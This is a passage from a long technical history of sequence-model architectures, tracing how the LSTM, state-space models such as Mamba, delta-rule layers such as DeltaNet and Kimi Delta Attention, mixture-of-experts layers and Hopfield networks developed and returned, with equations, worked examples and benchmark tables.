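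- The gates need the previous output $h_{t-1}$, so the steps of a training text have to run one after another.

The LSTM fell out of use mostly in language processing. DeepMind's StarCraft program and OpenAI's Dota 2 program used LSTMs after 2017, as did a 2022 system for controlling the magnets of a fusion reactor. Flood forecasters still use them.

### The additive path in residual networks

Very deep image networks had the same trouble as recurrent ones, since an error signal that passes through 100 layers also picks up 100 factors. In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber applied the LSTM's remedy to layers instead of time steps. In their highway network, one gate $g$ controls how much of a layer's input $x$ passes straight through, and another gate $t$ how much of the layer's own result $H(x)$ gets added:

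$$y=g(x)\,x+t(x)\,H(x)$$

In December, Kaiming He and colleagues presented the residual network, or ResNet, which has no gates and computes $y=x+H(x)$. The slope of $y$ with respect to $x$ is one plus the slope of $H$, so part of the signal always gets through. They trained networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet. The Wikipedia article *Residual neural network* describes a ResNet as a highway network with its gates open.

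The transformer, which displaced the LSTM, also adds the input of each attention operation to that operation's output. It therefore depends on the same kind of additive path as the LSTM, but the path runs through the network's layers instead of through time.

Credit for residual connections is disputed. In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) calls the ResNet paper the most cited scientific article of the 21st century and traces its central idea to Hochreiter's self-connection with weight 1.0, introduced 24 years earlier. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) acknowledges that telling this history may look like a conflict of interest, but considers documenting it a duty.

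The mathematical connection holds, because a recurrent unit with a self-weight of one, unrolled into a stack of layers, has the same additive path as a ResNet. The claim to be first is less secure, because Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock had already used "short-cut connections" around layers in 1988. However, their connections had ordinary weights with random starting values, so they did not pass the signal on unchanged.

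In a newsletter essay in *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier takes a middle position. He or she credits the thesis with the diagnosis and the first remedy, the highway network with making very deep layered networks trainable, and ResNet with a simplified version that became hugely influential. Akmaier also endorses Schmidhuber's rule that inventors should get credit for inventing and popularizers for popularizing. That seems fair, but extending the 1991 idea from time steps to layers was not trivial either. Schmidhuber's own group, which knew the idea better than anyone, did not publish that extension until 2015. Much of the delay was probably unavoidable, since few people could train networks deep enough to need the remedy before GPUs and ImageNet.

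### What xLSTM changes

In 2024, Beck and colleagues, with Hochreiter as senior author, tried to remove the LSTM's three weaknesses and test how well the design could perform in language modeling. Their xLSTM has two kinds of layer.

The sLSTM layer stays close to the original. Its input gate is an exponential, $i_t=\exp(\tilde{i}_t)$, where $\tilde{i}_t$ is the same weighted sum as before, and the forget gate may be exponential too. A second running total, the normalizer $n_t$, adds up the gate values, and the cell outputs the ratio of the two:

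$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,z_t,\qquad n_t=f_t\,n_{t-1}+i_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\,\frac{c_t}{n_t}$$

The memory is now a weighted average of everything stored, and a new item can have any positive weight. Suppose the cell has stored −1 with a weight of 1, and a much better match with the value +1 arrives. If $\tilde{i}_t=5$, the new item has a weight of about 148, and the average moves to 0.99 even with the forget gate fully open. A logistic input gate cannot go above 1, so the new item could at best cancel the old one unless the forget gate reduced the old one.

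The mLSTM layer replaces the single number $c_t$ with a square matrix $C_t$. From each input it computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, as a transformer does. It stores the pair by adding the matrix $v_t k_t^{\top}$, whose entries are all the products of one number from the value and one from the key:

$$C_t=f_t\,C_{t-1}+i_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}$$

To read the memory, the layer multiplies $C_t$ by the query and divides by a normalizer. The result weights each stored value by how well its key matches the query, so one matrix can hold many key-value pairs, though they interfere somewhat with each other.

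The mLSTM's gates depend only on the current input. They no longer read $h_{t-1}$, a link that Beck and colleagues call memory mixing. The computer can therefore work out every gate for a whole training text at once, and the memory at step $t$ becomes a plain sum:

$$C_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}f_r\Big)\,i_s\,v_s k_s^{\top}$$

No term in this sum depends on the output of an earlier step, so training can run in parallel. The sLSTM keeps memory mixing, so it has to run step by step, but with a custom GPU program it usually takes less than twice as long as the mLSTM.

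Each kind of layer has its own strength. Memory mixing lets a network keep track of a changing condition, such as whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. In tests by Beck and colleagues, designs without memory mixing, including transformers, could not solve that task. When the task was to recall up to 256 stored pairs from a text of 2,048 items, a half-and-half combination of the two layers outperformed every other design except the transformer.

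### How much of the 1997 design is left

| | 1997 cell | With forget gate, 2000 | sLSTM, 2024 | mLSTM, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in each cell | one number | one number | one number and a normalizer | a matrix and a normalizer |
| Share of old memory kept | always all of it | learned | learned | learned |
| Input gate | logistic | logistic | exponential | exponential |
| Gates read the previous output | yes | yes | yes | no |
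| Training steps run in parallel | no | no | no | yes |

The additive memory and the input and output gates have survived throughout. The sLSTM revises the old cell, so it can reasonably be called a revival. The mLSTM is much further from that cell. Beck and colleagues name several recent designs as its closest relatives, including Mamba, RWKV and gated linear attention. They trace its storage rule to associative memories from the 1970s and to Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers of the early 1990s, the same ancestors that Schlag and colleagues identified for linear attention.

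One of the two main versions of xLSTM has seven mLSTM layers for every sLSTM layer, so 42 of its 48 layers are mLSTM, and the other version has no sLSTM layers. Most of xLSTM is therefore better described as linear attention with LSTM-style gates. It revives old ideas, but its matrix memory comes from a different line of work than the 1997 paper, and its parallel training depends on removing a connection that the original cell had.

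## State-space models and the delta rule: mathematics from control and signal processing

Most of xLSTM is linear attention with gates, and two older ideas from engineering mathematics lead to nearly the same kind of layer. Rudolf Kalman's 1960 equations for systems that change over time underlie state-space models such as S4 and Mamba. The delta rule, from the same year, underlies DeltaNet and its successors. Most of the work that made these equations useful in language models dates from after 2018.

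### The state equations

Kalman wanted to estimate quantities that no instrument measures directly, such as the exact velocity of a spacecraft, from a stream of noisy readings. His method helped the Apollo missions navigate. It describes a system by a list of numbers $h$, the state, which changes with an input $x$ and produces an output $y$:

$$h'(t)=A\,h(t)+B\,x(t),\qquad y(t)=C\,h(t)$$

The matrix $A$ determines how the state changes by itself, $B$ how the input changes it, and $C$ how the state produces the output. An engineer usually knows these matrices from physics and wants to find the state. In a neural network, the state serves as a memory, and training adjusts the matrices. The revived layers use Kalman's equations but not his method for estimating the state.

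Text arrives one item at a time, so a program needs a rule for getting from one step to the next. Control engineers call the conversion discretization. One standard version, the zero-order hold, assumes that the input stays constant during a step of length $\Delta$, which gives an exact solution:

$$h_t=\bar A\,h_{t-1}+\bar B\,x_t,\qquad \bar A=e^{\Delta A},\qquad \bar B=A^{-1}(e^{\Delta A}-I)B$$

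If the state is a single number and $A=-0.693$, $B=0.693$, $C=1$ and $\Delta=1$, then $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are both 0.5, so each step halves the old state and adds half the new input. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 2, the state goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.25, then to 0.125 + 1 = 1.125.

The last output can also be written as a weighted sum of the inputs, $y_3=0.125\,x_1+0.25\,x_2+0.5\,x_3$. The weights depend only on how long ago each input arrived, so this is a convolution. The layer can therefore run as a recurrence when it generates text, and as a convolution during training, when the whole text is available at once.

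### A memory made of polynomials

A state of one number mixes all past inputs into a single fading total. A longer state can hold more, but only if $A$ is chosen well. Otherwise, old inputs fade within a few steps or grow without limit, for the same reason that error signals vanish or explode in an ordinary recurrent network.

Aaron Voelker, Ivana Kajić and Chris Eliasmith proposed the Legendre Memory Unit in 2019. Its state approximates the input over a sliding window of recent time as a weighted sum of a flat line, a slope, a parabola and so on. Each number in the state is the weight of one curve. These curves are the Legendre polynomials, which mathematicians have known since the 18th century.

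*HiPPO* (2020) turned the idea into a general method for deriving $A$ from a decision about how much each part of the past should count. If all of it counts equally, a state of three numbers follows

$$h'(t)=\frac{1}{t}\left(\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&0\\-\sqrt3&-2&0\\-\sqrt5&-\sqrt{15}&-3\end{bmatrix}h(t)+\begin{bmatrix}1\\\sqrt3\\\sqrt5\end{bmatrix}x(t)\right)$$

The top row of the matrix is the rule for a running average, so the first number is the mean of everything received so far. The second number shows whether the input has been rising or falling, and the third shows how it has curved. More numbers add finer detail. The matrix comes from a formula, so the memory works before any training.

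*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) introduced S4, a layer that made this memory practical inside a large network. The convolution weights for a sequence of 16,000 items involve every power of $\bar A$ up to nearly the 16,000th, which takes too long to compute directly. S4 rewrites $A$ as a diagonal matrix of complex numbers plus a small correction, which makes the weights faster to compute, and then applies them with a fast convolution method. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that the computation for $N$ items is proportional to $N\log N$, compared with $N^2$ for a transformer. For 16,000 items, that is roughly 220,000 against 256 million, before constant factors. The S4 layers are linear, but a deep S4 network applies a nonlinear function at each position after every layer, as *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) explains.

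These networks did very well on long sequences of signals. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, reported that their variant, S5, averaged 87.4 percent on a benchmark of long sequences and 98.5 percent on its hardest task. But several language models with fixed, complex-valued state equations did noticeably worse than transformers, according to Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Mamba-3*. When $A$ and $B$ are fixed, the network processes every word the same way, whether the word is "the" or a name that matters for the next ten pages.

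### Mamba and Mamba-2

*Mamba* (2023) made $B$, $C$ and the step length $\Delta$ depend on the input, so the layer computes new values for each item. In the one-number example, $\Delta=0.01$ keeps 99.3 percent of the old state and adds almost nothing, while $\Delta=10$ keeps 0.1 percent and effectively starts again. The step length therefore acts as both the forget gate and the input gate of an LSTM, but the layer computes it without reading its own previous output.

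The convolution no longer works because its weights now change with the text, so Mamba uses a parallel scan, which combines the steps of a linear recurrence in any grouping. *Mamba* reports results that match or exceed those of strong transformers, but Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, limit that claim to small and medium models.

Dao and Gu's own layer, Mamba-2, simplifies $A$ to a single number, so each step multiplies the whole state by one decay factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. The output is then

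$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}\big(\alpha_{s+1}\cdots\alpha_t\big)\,(C_t\cdot B_s)\,\Delta_s x_s$$

This formula is attention without the softmax, with $C_t$ as the query, $B_s$ as the key and $\Delta_s x_s$ as the value. The decay factors give older items less weight. If every $\alpha$ equals one, the formula becomes plain linear attention.

The new form made training faster because it could use the special circuits GPUs have for multiplying matrices. Dao and Gu report that the core of Mamba-2 runs two to eight times faster than Mamba's. *When control meets large language models* (2026) attributes the speed to splitting one large matrix into blocks. According to Lahoti and colleagues, the simplification also made Mamba-2 less expressive than the first Mamba, and it does worse when both use the same computing resources to generate text.

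### Mamba-3

In March 2026 Lahoti and colleagues, including Dao and Gu, went back to the state equations for three improvements.

They began with the discretization. The Mamba paper gave the zero-order hold as its formula, but the released code replaced $\bar B$ with the simpler $\Delta B$. In the one-number example this gives 0.693 instead of 0.5, an error of 39 percent, though with $\Delta=0.1$ the error is only about 3.5 percent. The developers write in *Mamba-3 Part 2* that the shortcut worked in practice but had always bothered them. Their replacement also uses the previous input:

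$$h_t=\alpha_t h_{t-1}+(1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t\,\alpha_t\,B_{t-1}x_{t-1}+\lambda_t\,\Delta_t\,B_t x_t$$

The network computes $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current item. Setting it to 1 gives Mamba-2's rule, and setting it to ½ gives the trapezoidal rule from calculus. The new rule is more accurate than Mamba-2's if $\lambda_t$ stays near ½, but the models did better when $\lambda_t$ could vary freely. Numerical accuracy is therefore probably not why the new rule helps. A likelier reason is that each write to memory now combines two neighboring inputs, as a small convolution would.

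In a test on a model with 440 million weights, the new rule lowered perplexity from 16.68 to 16.49. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, and lower is better. Adding learned constants to $B$ and $C$ lowered it further, to 15.72. With both changes, keeping the separate short convolution that earlier Mamba layers needed made results slightly worse.

The second improvement brought back complex numbers, which the first Mamba had dropped because they did not seem to help with language. Multiplying by a complex number can rotate a state as well as shrink it. Rotation can solve parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. If the state is an arrow that starts out pointing right and turns 180 degrees at each 1, then after 1, 0, 1, 1 it points left, so the count is odd. Mamba-2 can shrink its state but cannot rotate it or flip its sign,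 so it has to add up the 1s, which fails on long sequences.

Rotating the whole state at each step would be slow. Mamba-3 instead adds up the angles and rotates $B$ and $C$ by the totals, which gives the same output. Transformers already used similar rotations, with fixed angles, to mark the positions of words. When trained on short sequences and tested on longer ones, Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity and Mamba-2 scored 0.9, where guessing scores about zero. The xLSTM experiments had suggested that such tasks require gates that read the previous output, as the original LSTM's do. Mamba-3 solves parity without such gates and still trains in parallel.

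The third change uses processing capacity that would otherwise go unused. To generate one item, a processor has to fetch the entire state from memory but performs only about 2.5 operations per byte, while Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 295 in the time it takes to move one byte. Mamba-3's multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) form therefore writes four key-value pairs to the state at each step instead of one, without making the state larger. On an H100, the core calculation for one step took 0.18 milliseconds, compared with 0.16 for the single-input form and 0.20 for Mamba-2. Training that part of the network takes about twice as long.

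Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens of text. One of the models used Gated DeltaNet, the leading delta-rule layer at that scale. The scores below are percentages. The first column is the average over seven tests of language and common sense, and the other columns show how well a model extracts facts from a text it has just read.

| Model | Language tests | Facts from web pages | Facts from documents |
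|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.8 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Mamba-3 | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 |
| Mamba-3, MIMO | 57.6 | 36.3 | 29.3 |

The MIMO model beats the transformer by 2.2 points on the language tests but trails it by 29 points on documents. A fixed-size memory has to discard details that attention can look up again. When the researchers put one attention layer after every five Mamba-3 layers, the scores for extracting facts rose to 58.5 and 65.9, above the transformer's. The researchers expect linear layers to be used mainly in such hybrids. The case for Mamba-3 is stronger on speed. It took about as long as a transformer of similar size to read and then generate 512 items, but at 16,384 items the transformer took seven times as long.

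### The delta rule as a memory

Widrow and Hoff's rule for a single unit with weights $w$, inputs $x$ and desired output $d$ is

$$w\leftarrow w+\beta\,(d-w\cdot x)\,x$$

For Adaline, $\beta$ was 1/17. Widrow and Hoff noticed that after the operator taught the machine a second pattern, a small error could reappear on the first. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, point out that the delta rule is basically linear regression done one example at a time, and that engineers also call it the LMS algorithm.

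Adaline changed its weights only during training. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed a network whose weights keep changing while it reads a sequence. A "slow" network learns by gradient descent in the usual way. At each step it produces instructions that alter the weights of a second, "fast" network, whose weights serve as short-term memory. *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets* (2022) describes the slow network as a programmer. In the simplest form each instruction is a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the fast weights $S$ change like an mLSTM's memory without the gates:

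$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues arrived at the same formula from the transformer. Without the softmax, attention weights each stored value by the match between its key and the query $q$, and the sum can be rearranged:

$$\sum_{s\le t} v_s\,(k_s^{\top}q)=\Big(\sum_{s\le t} v_s k_s^{\top}\Big)q=S_t\,q$$

The left side compares the query with every earlier item, while the right side multiplies it once by a fixed-size memory. A year later Schlag and colleagues pointed out that linear attention was the fast weight programmer of 1991, apart from some details of how it normalizes its output.

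The interference that led them to adopt the delta rule has a geometric cause. If keys have $d$ numbers each, at most $d$ of them can be perpendicular to one another, and keys that are not perpendicular retrieve parts of each other's values. With the delta rule, the layer first reads what the memory holds for the current key and then writes only the correction:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

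The slow network also chooses $\beta_t$, the strength of each write.

Suppose the memory is empty, $\beta=1$, and the layer stores the value $(3,1)$ under the key $(1,0)$. Reading with that key gives nothing yet, so the correction is the whole value:

$$S_1=\begin{bmatrix}3\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Now the text changes the value for that key to $(5,2)$. The memory returns $(3,1)$, so the correction is $(2,1)$:

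$$S_2=\begin{bmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}2\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}5&0\\2&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The key now retrieves $(5,2)$. An additive memory would instead return the sum of the old and new values, $(8,3)$.

The rule still leaves some interference. If the layer next stores $(1,1)$ under the overlapping key $(0.6,0.8)$, the new key retrieves exactly $(1,1)$, but the old one now retrieves $(3.8,1.88)$ instead of $(5,2)$. Adaline's operator saw the same effect on the meter in 1960.

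### From DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention

The 2021 network, DeltaNet, was slow to train. Each correction depends on what the memory already holds, which depends on every earlier correction, so as *TPTT* (2025) observes, the update is inherently sequential. The update can also take the form

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})+\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

This is linear in $S_{t-1}$, so several steps combine into one multiplication by a product of matrices. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) used this property to process a text in chunks. Its algorithm stores the products compactly, using a method Christian Bischof and Charles Van Loan developed in the 1980s for general numerical work. This made it possible to test DeltaNet on language models of moderate size, where it compared well with other linear recurrent designs.

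DeltaNet still had no quick way to clear its memory, because each step corrects the value for only one key. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) added a forget gate $\alpha_t$ that can shrink the whole memory at once, for example when a text changes subject. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins had made much the same change to the LSTM in 2000.

Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2025, replaces Gated DeltaNet's single gate with a list of gates. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that the new layer reduces to Gated DeltaNet when all the gates are equal. In the worked example, Kimi Delta Attention could keep the first column of the matrix and halve the second, whereas Gated DeltaNet could only shrink both columns together.

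By this point the two lines of work differed mainly in how they treat the old memory before writing to it:

| Layer | Factor on the old memory | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, 2020 | $1$ | keeps everything |
| DeltaNet, 2021 | $I-\beta kk^{\top}$ | corrects the value for the current key |
| Mamba-2, May 2024 | $\alpha$ | fades everything at one rate |
| Gated DeltaNet, December 2024 | $\alpha\,(I-\beta kk^{\top})$ | fades and corrects |
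| Kimi Delta Attention, October 2025 | $D\,(I-\beta kk^{\top})$, with $D$ diagonal | fades each key feature at its own rate and corrects |
| Mamba-3, March 2026 | $\alpha$ and a rotation | fades and rotates |

Delta-rule layers can also solve parity. If $\beta$ can go up to 2 instead of 1, the factor $1-\beta$ can reach −1, so a write can flip the sign of a stored value. In Lahoti and colleagues' tests, a Gated DeltaNet with this wider range matched Mamba-3 on parity and scored higher on arithmetic with brackets, 93.5 to 87.8.

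To compare Kimi Linear with full attention, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with the same recipe, each on 1.4 trillion tokens. The full-attention model stored its keys and values in compressed form. Kimi Linear had three delta-rule layers for every attention layer, according to Moonshot AI's model card. The third model was a hybrid that used Gated DeltaNet.

| Model | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Long texts (RULER) |
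|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 47.2 | 81.3 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 47.9 | 80.5 |
| Kimi Linear | 51.0 | 84.3 |

Gated DeltaNet made little difference, gaining 0.7 points on one test and losing 0.8 on the other. Kimi Linear's advantage over full attention therefore seems to come mostly from the team's 2025 additions, above all the separate gates, and not from the 1960 rule alone. These scores don't include a model with the gates but without the rule, so the gates may still need the rule to work so well.

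In Kimi Linear, only a quarter of the layers keep a store of past tokens that grows with the text. The store is therefore up to 75 percent smaller than in a model where every layer keeps one, and with a million tokens of context, Kimi Linear generated text up to six times as fast. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how Moonshot AI later enlarged the design into K3.

Researchers have kept modifying the rule in 2026. Kimi Delta Attention uses a single number, $\beta$, to set both how much it erases and how much it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2, by Ali Hatamizadeh, Yejin Choi and Jan Kautz, sets the two amounts separately. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) lets the layer erase at one address and write at another, and *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) adds a second direction in which to erase. *Complex KDA* (2026) tries to widen the range of tasks that Kimi's layer can express.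 *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* tests its own design against Mamba-3 and three delta-rule layers, so the descendants of Kalman's equations and of Widrow and Hoff's rule now compete directly. The paper also cites findings that linear attention becomes faster than full attention only from about 8,000 items of context, which helps explain why demand for it was low while texts were short.

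### Which parts could have come sooner

The state equations, the discretization rules, the Legendre polynomials and the delta rule were available by 1960. The new parts were the choice of $A$, the input-dependent parameters, the separate forget gates, the parallel algorithms and the GPU code that made them fast.

HiPPO's matrix is the clearest example of an idea that could have come much earlier. It follows from a formula, and a small version would have run on the computers that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used in the 1990s. Researchers could have compared a polynomial memory with the LSTM on the artificial tasks in the 1997 LSTM paper. Success on those tasks would have helped with speech and other signals sooner than with language, where fixed state equations fell short even on modern hardware.

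The LSTM's gates already depended on the input, so input dependence was not new in 2023. Mamba left the previous output out of its gates, which made parallel training possible. Parallel training was of little use before researchers had parallel processors and a great deal of text, so a language model like Mamba could probably have arrived only a few years earlier.

The delta rule and fast weights both existed in 1991, but nobody seems to have combined them in this form until 2021. The combination needs only one extra read of the memory per step. Schmidhuber's group also had a suitable test by 2000, when it ran LSTMs on endless streams that required them to replace old memory contents with new ones. Much of the 30-year delay therefore looks avoidable for small networks. For large language models, the obstacle was training speed. The mathematics behind the parallel algorithm dates from the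 1980s, and by 2017 Nvidia was selling GPUs with circuits for multiplying matrices. The algorithm appeared in 2024, so the avoidable delay was at most seven years counting from 2017, or three counting from DeltaNet's publication.

Rotation was absent for the shortest time. S4 used complex numbers in 2021, Mamba dropped them in 2023, and Mamba-3 restored them a little over two years later. A decay factor of −1 would also have solved parity, but *Mamba-3 Part 2* explains that the existing code handled decay factors as logarithms, which rules out negative numbers, and would have needed rewriting. Language scores gave researchers little reason to rewrite it.

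## How many designs came back, and how many did not

Convolutional networks, the LSTM, state-space models and the delta rule all came back, though some only in part. Mixture-of-experts layers, which run only a few parts of a network for each input, also came back and are now common in large language models. Hopfield networks, a type of memory from 1982, came back mainly as a way to explain attention.

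| Design | First published | First competitive result | General use | Delay | What it waited for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1979 | mid-1990s, reading checks | 2012 | 33 years | backpropagation, GPUs, labeled photographs |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2009, handwriting | 2016 | 19 years | a forget gate, more data and computing power |
| State-space models | 1960 | 2021, long sequences | about 2024, in hybrids | about 64 years | a good choice of $A$, input-dependent parameters, GPU code |
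| Delta rule as a memory | 1960 | 2024, mid-sized language models | from 2025, in hybrids | about 65 years | fast weights, a parallel algorithm, forget gates |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017, language modeling and translation | early 2020s | about 30 years | a sparse gate, GPU clusters, very large texts |
| Hopfield networks | 1982 | none as a separate design | none | no end date | a stronger update rule |

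The two longest delays are measured from engineering equations unrelated to language. They shrink to four or five years if measured from the first networks that used those equations as a trainable memory, which appeared in 2019 and 2021.

### Mixture of experts

When one network learns several subtasks, a weight change that helps with one can undo what the network has learned about another. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) divided the work among several small networks, called experts. A separate gating network receives the same input and computes a positive share $p_i$ for each expert, with the shares adding up to one.

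Two of the four, Robert Jacobs and Geoffrey Hinton, had presented the idea at a summer school in 1988. Systems from 1989 and 1990 compared the desired output $d$ with a blend of the experts' outputs $o_i$. The 1991 paper instead averaged the experts' separate errors:

$$E_{\text{blend}}=\Big\|d-\sum_i p_i\,o_i\Big\|^2,\qquad E_{1991}=\sum_i p_i\,\|d-o_i\|^2$$

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two experts with equal shares answer 6 and 14. The blend is 10, so the first formula gives an error of zero and neither expert learns. The second gives an error of 16, so each expert is trained to reach the right answer by itself. The gate shifts its shares toward whichever expert does better, and eventually it usually picks one expert for each input.

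The test was to distinguish four vowels using two sound frequencies, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. A mixture of four expert networks needed 1,124 passes through the data on average, while an ordinary network of similar size needed 2,209. Both then scored 90 percent on new speakers. The speed advantage may not be robust, since a modern rerun, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, did not reproduce it. The experts did reach higher average accuracy in that rerun. With ten vowels, Nowlan and Hinton's *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (1991) reported 15.1 percent error on new speakers for the mixture and 23.3 percent for a single network.

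The 1991 design ran every expert on every input and took a weighted average of their outputs, so it saved no computation. In the four-vowel test, all but two or three experts ended up with a weight of practically zero, but the program still ran them.

Researchers spent the next two decades on variations of the mixture of experts. Jordan and Jacobs arranged the experts in a hierarchy in 1994, and others used support vector machines as experts. In nearly all of this work the mixture was the whole model. In 2013 David Eigen and colleagues used mixtures as layers inside a deep network, and suggested that such layers could skip most of their experts.

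Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the skipping work at scale. The layer's output is a weighted sum over $n$ experts:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

The gate computes a score for each expert and adds random noise to help spread the work among them. It keeps the $k$ highest scores, applies softmax to those and gives every other expert a weight of zero. If four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and $k=2$, the first gets a weight of 0.73, the second gets 0.27, and the computer doesn't run the other two. A network can therefore have many more parameters without doing much more arithmetic per word.

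Shazeer and colleagues listed several reasons why earlier attempts to switch off parts of a network had disappointed, including that GPUs are much better at arithmetic than at branching and are efficient only when they process many inputs together. If each input goes to 4 of 4,096 experts, the average expert receives only one input in 1,024. The team therefore pooled the inputs from all its GPUs and sent every word of a training text through the layer at once. This was possible because the layer sat between two LSTM layers rather than inside the recurrence, where each step would have had to wait for the one before.

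The gate also tended to keep choosing the same few experts, which then got more training and were chosen even more often. To prevent this, the team added a penalty for uneven use. Finally, earlier experiments had used at most 600,000 images, probably too few to train even millions of weights well. The 2017 team had 829 million words of news text. The table gives the team's results after ten passes through that text. Lower perplexity is better, and the weight counts exclude the input and output layers.

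| Model | Weights | Multiply-and-add steps per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier LSTM | 151 million | 151 million | 34.7 |
| Small-budget mixture | 4.3 billion | 8.9 million | 34.1 |
| Medium-budget mixture | 4.3 billion | 33.8 million | 31.3 |
| Large-budget mixture | 4.4 billion | 142.7 million | 28.0 |

The small-budget model beat the LSTM with 6 percent of the arithmetic and about an eighth of the GPU time. It trained for 15 hours on 16 GPUs, while the LSTM took 59 hours on 32.

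Shazeer's team aimed for a model with a trillion weights. A few years later, Google's GShard moved the expert layers into transformers, and its Switch Transformer, which sends each item to only one expert, passed a trillion weights. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) also cites work that uses the layers for speech recognition. DeepSeekMoE, from 2024, divides the experts into smaller ones and adds a few that always run. Idle experts are still a problem, and *E = T\*H/(O+B)* (2026) cites recent work on how "dead" experts can recover.

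Someone could have written down the sparse gate in the 1990s, but extra weights are of little use without enough data to train them. The news text and GPU clusters were both available by 2013, when Eigen's group suggested skipping experts, so probably about four years of the delay were avoidable.

### Hopfield networks

John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns of +1s and −1s and can restore one from a damaged copy. Schmidhuber points out that Shun'ichi Amari had published the basic equations in 1972, building on a model from 1920s physics. The network stores its patterns in a matrix, $W=\sum_m p_m p_m^{\top}$, where each $p_m$ is one pattern. Linear attention uses the same storage rule, except that its keys and values can differ.

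To recall a pattern, the network multiplies its current state by $W$, keeps only the signs, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose it has stored $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and starts from $(1,-1,-1,-1)$, which has one error. Multiplying by $W$ gives $(2,2,-2,-2)$, whose signs match the stored pattern. When the network stores many patterns, they interfere with each other, so a network of 1,000 units can hold only about 140 random ones.

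Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield greatly increased the capacity in 2016 by making the response to a close match much stronger. In 2020 a group that included Sepp Hochreiter published a version for ordinary numbers, with the stored patterns as the rows of a matrix $P$:

$$x_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\,xP^{\top})\,P$$

This update rule for the Hopfield network is the transformer's attention formula, with the state $x$ as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values. The transformer was already three years old, so people could use the Hopfield network to explain attention, but it had not led to attention's invention.

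In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) tested whether the connection could also improve transformers. The full Hopfield equations include a second state that ordinary attention leaves out. When they put it back, each layer inherited part of the matching scores from the layer before. Perplexity fell from 22.87 to 20.70 in a small version of the language model GPT-2, with no additional weights. In a more modern design, it fell only from 14.49 to 14.29. The idea seems useful, but these models are too small to tell whether it would matter in a large one.

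### Boltzmann machines, revived and dropped

A Boltzmann machine is a Hopfield network with hidden units, in which every unit switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its inputs. David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described how to train one in 1985. During training, the network has to settle into typical states again and again, both with data and without, which was far too slow for large networks.

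In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh revived a restricted form of the Boltzmann machine that has no connections within a layer. They trained one layer at a time on unlabeled images, stacked the layers and then adjusted the whole stack. The resulting network misread 1.25 percent of the MNIST digits, compared with 1.4 percent for a standard support vector machine. Neither method had built-in knowledge of images. The result countered the belief that deep networks were too hard to train. Other groups soon built convolutional versions for images and sound, which *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) cites.

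The revival of Boltzmann machines lasted about six years. In 2012, labeled photographs, GPUs and ReLUs made it possible to train AlexNet from random weights, without a Boltzmann machine. The revival contributed to the method that replaced it, because AlexNet's designers took the ReLU from a 2010 paper that had proposed it as an improvement to Boltzmann machines.

### Capsule networks and neural Turing machines

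Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton presented a capsule network in 2017. It groups units into capsules, short lists of numbers that describe a part of an object and its position. A capsule passes its output mainly to those capsules in the next layer whose other inputs agree with it, and the network finds this agreement over several rounds of calculation. The network did very well on MNIST, with 0.25 percent error. On small color photographs, seven capsule networks combined got 10.6 percent wrong, well behind the best convolutional networks of the time. Hooker described how the repeated rounds also run poorly on GPUs, so testing whether larger versions would catch up took a lot of computing time.

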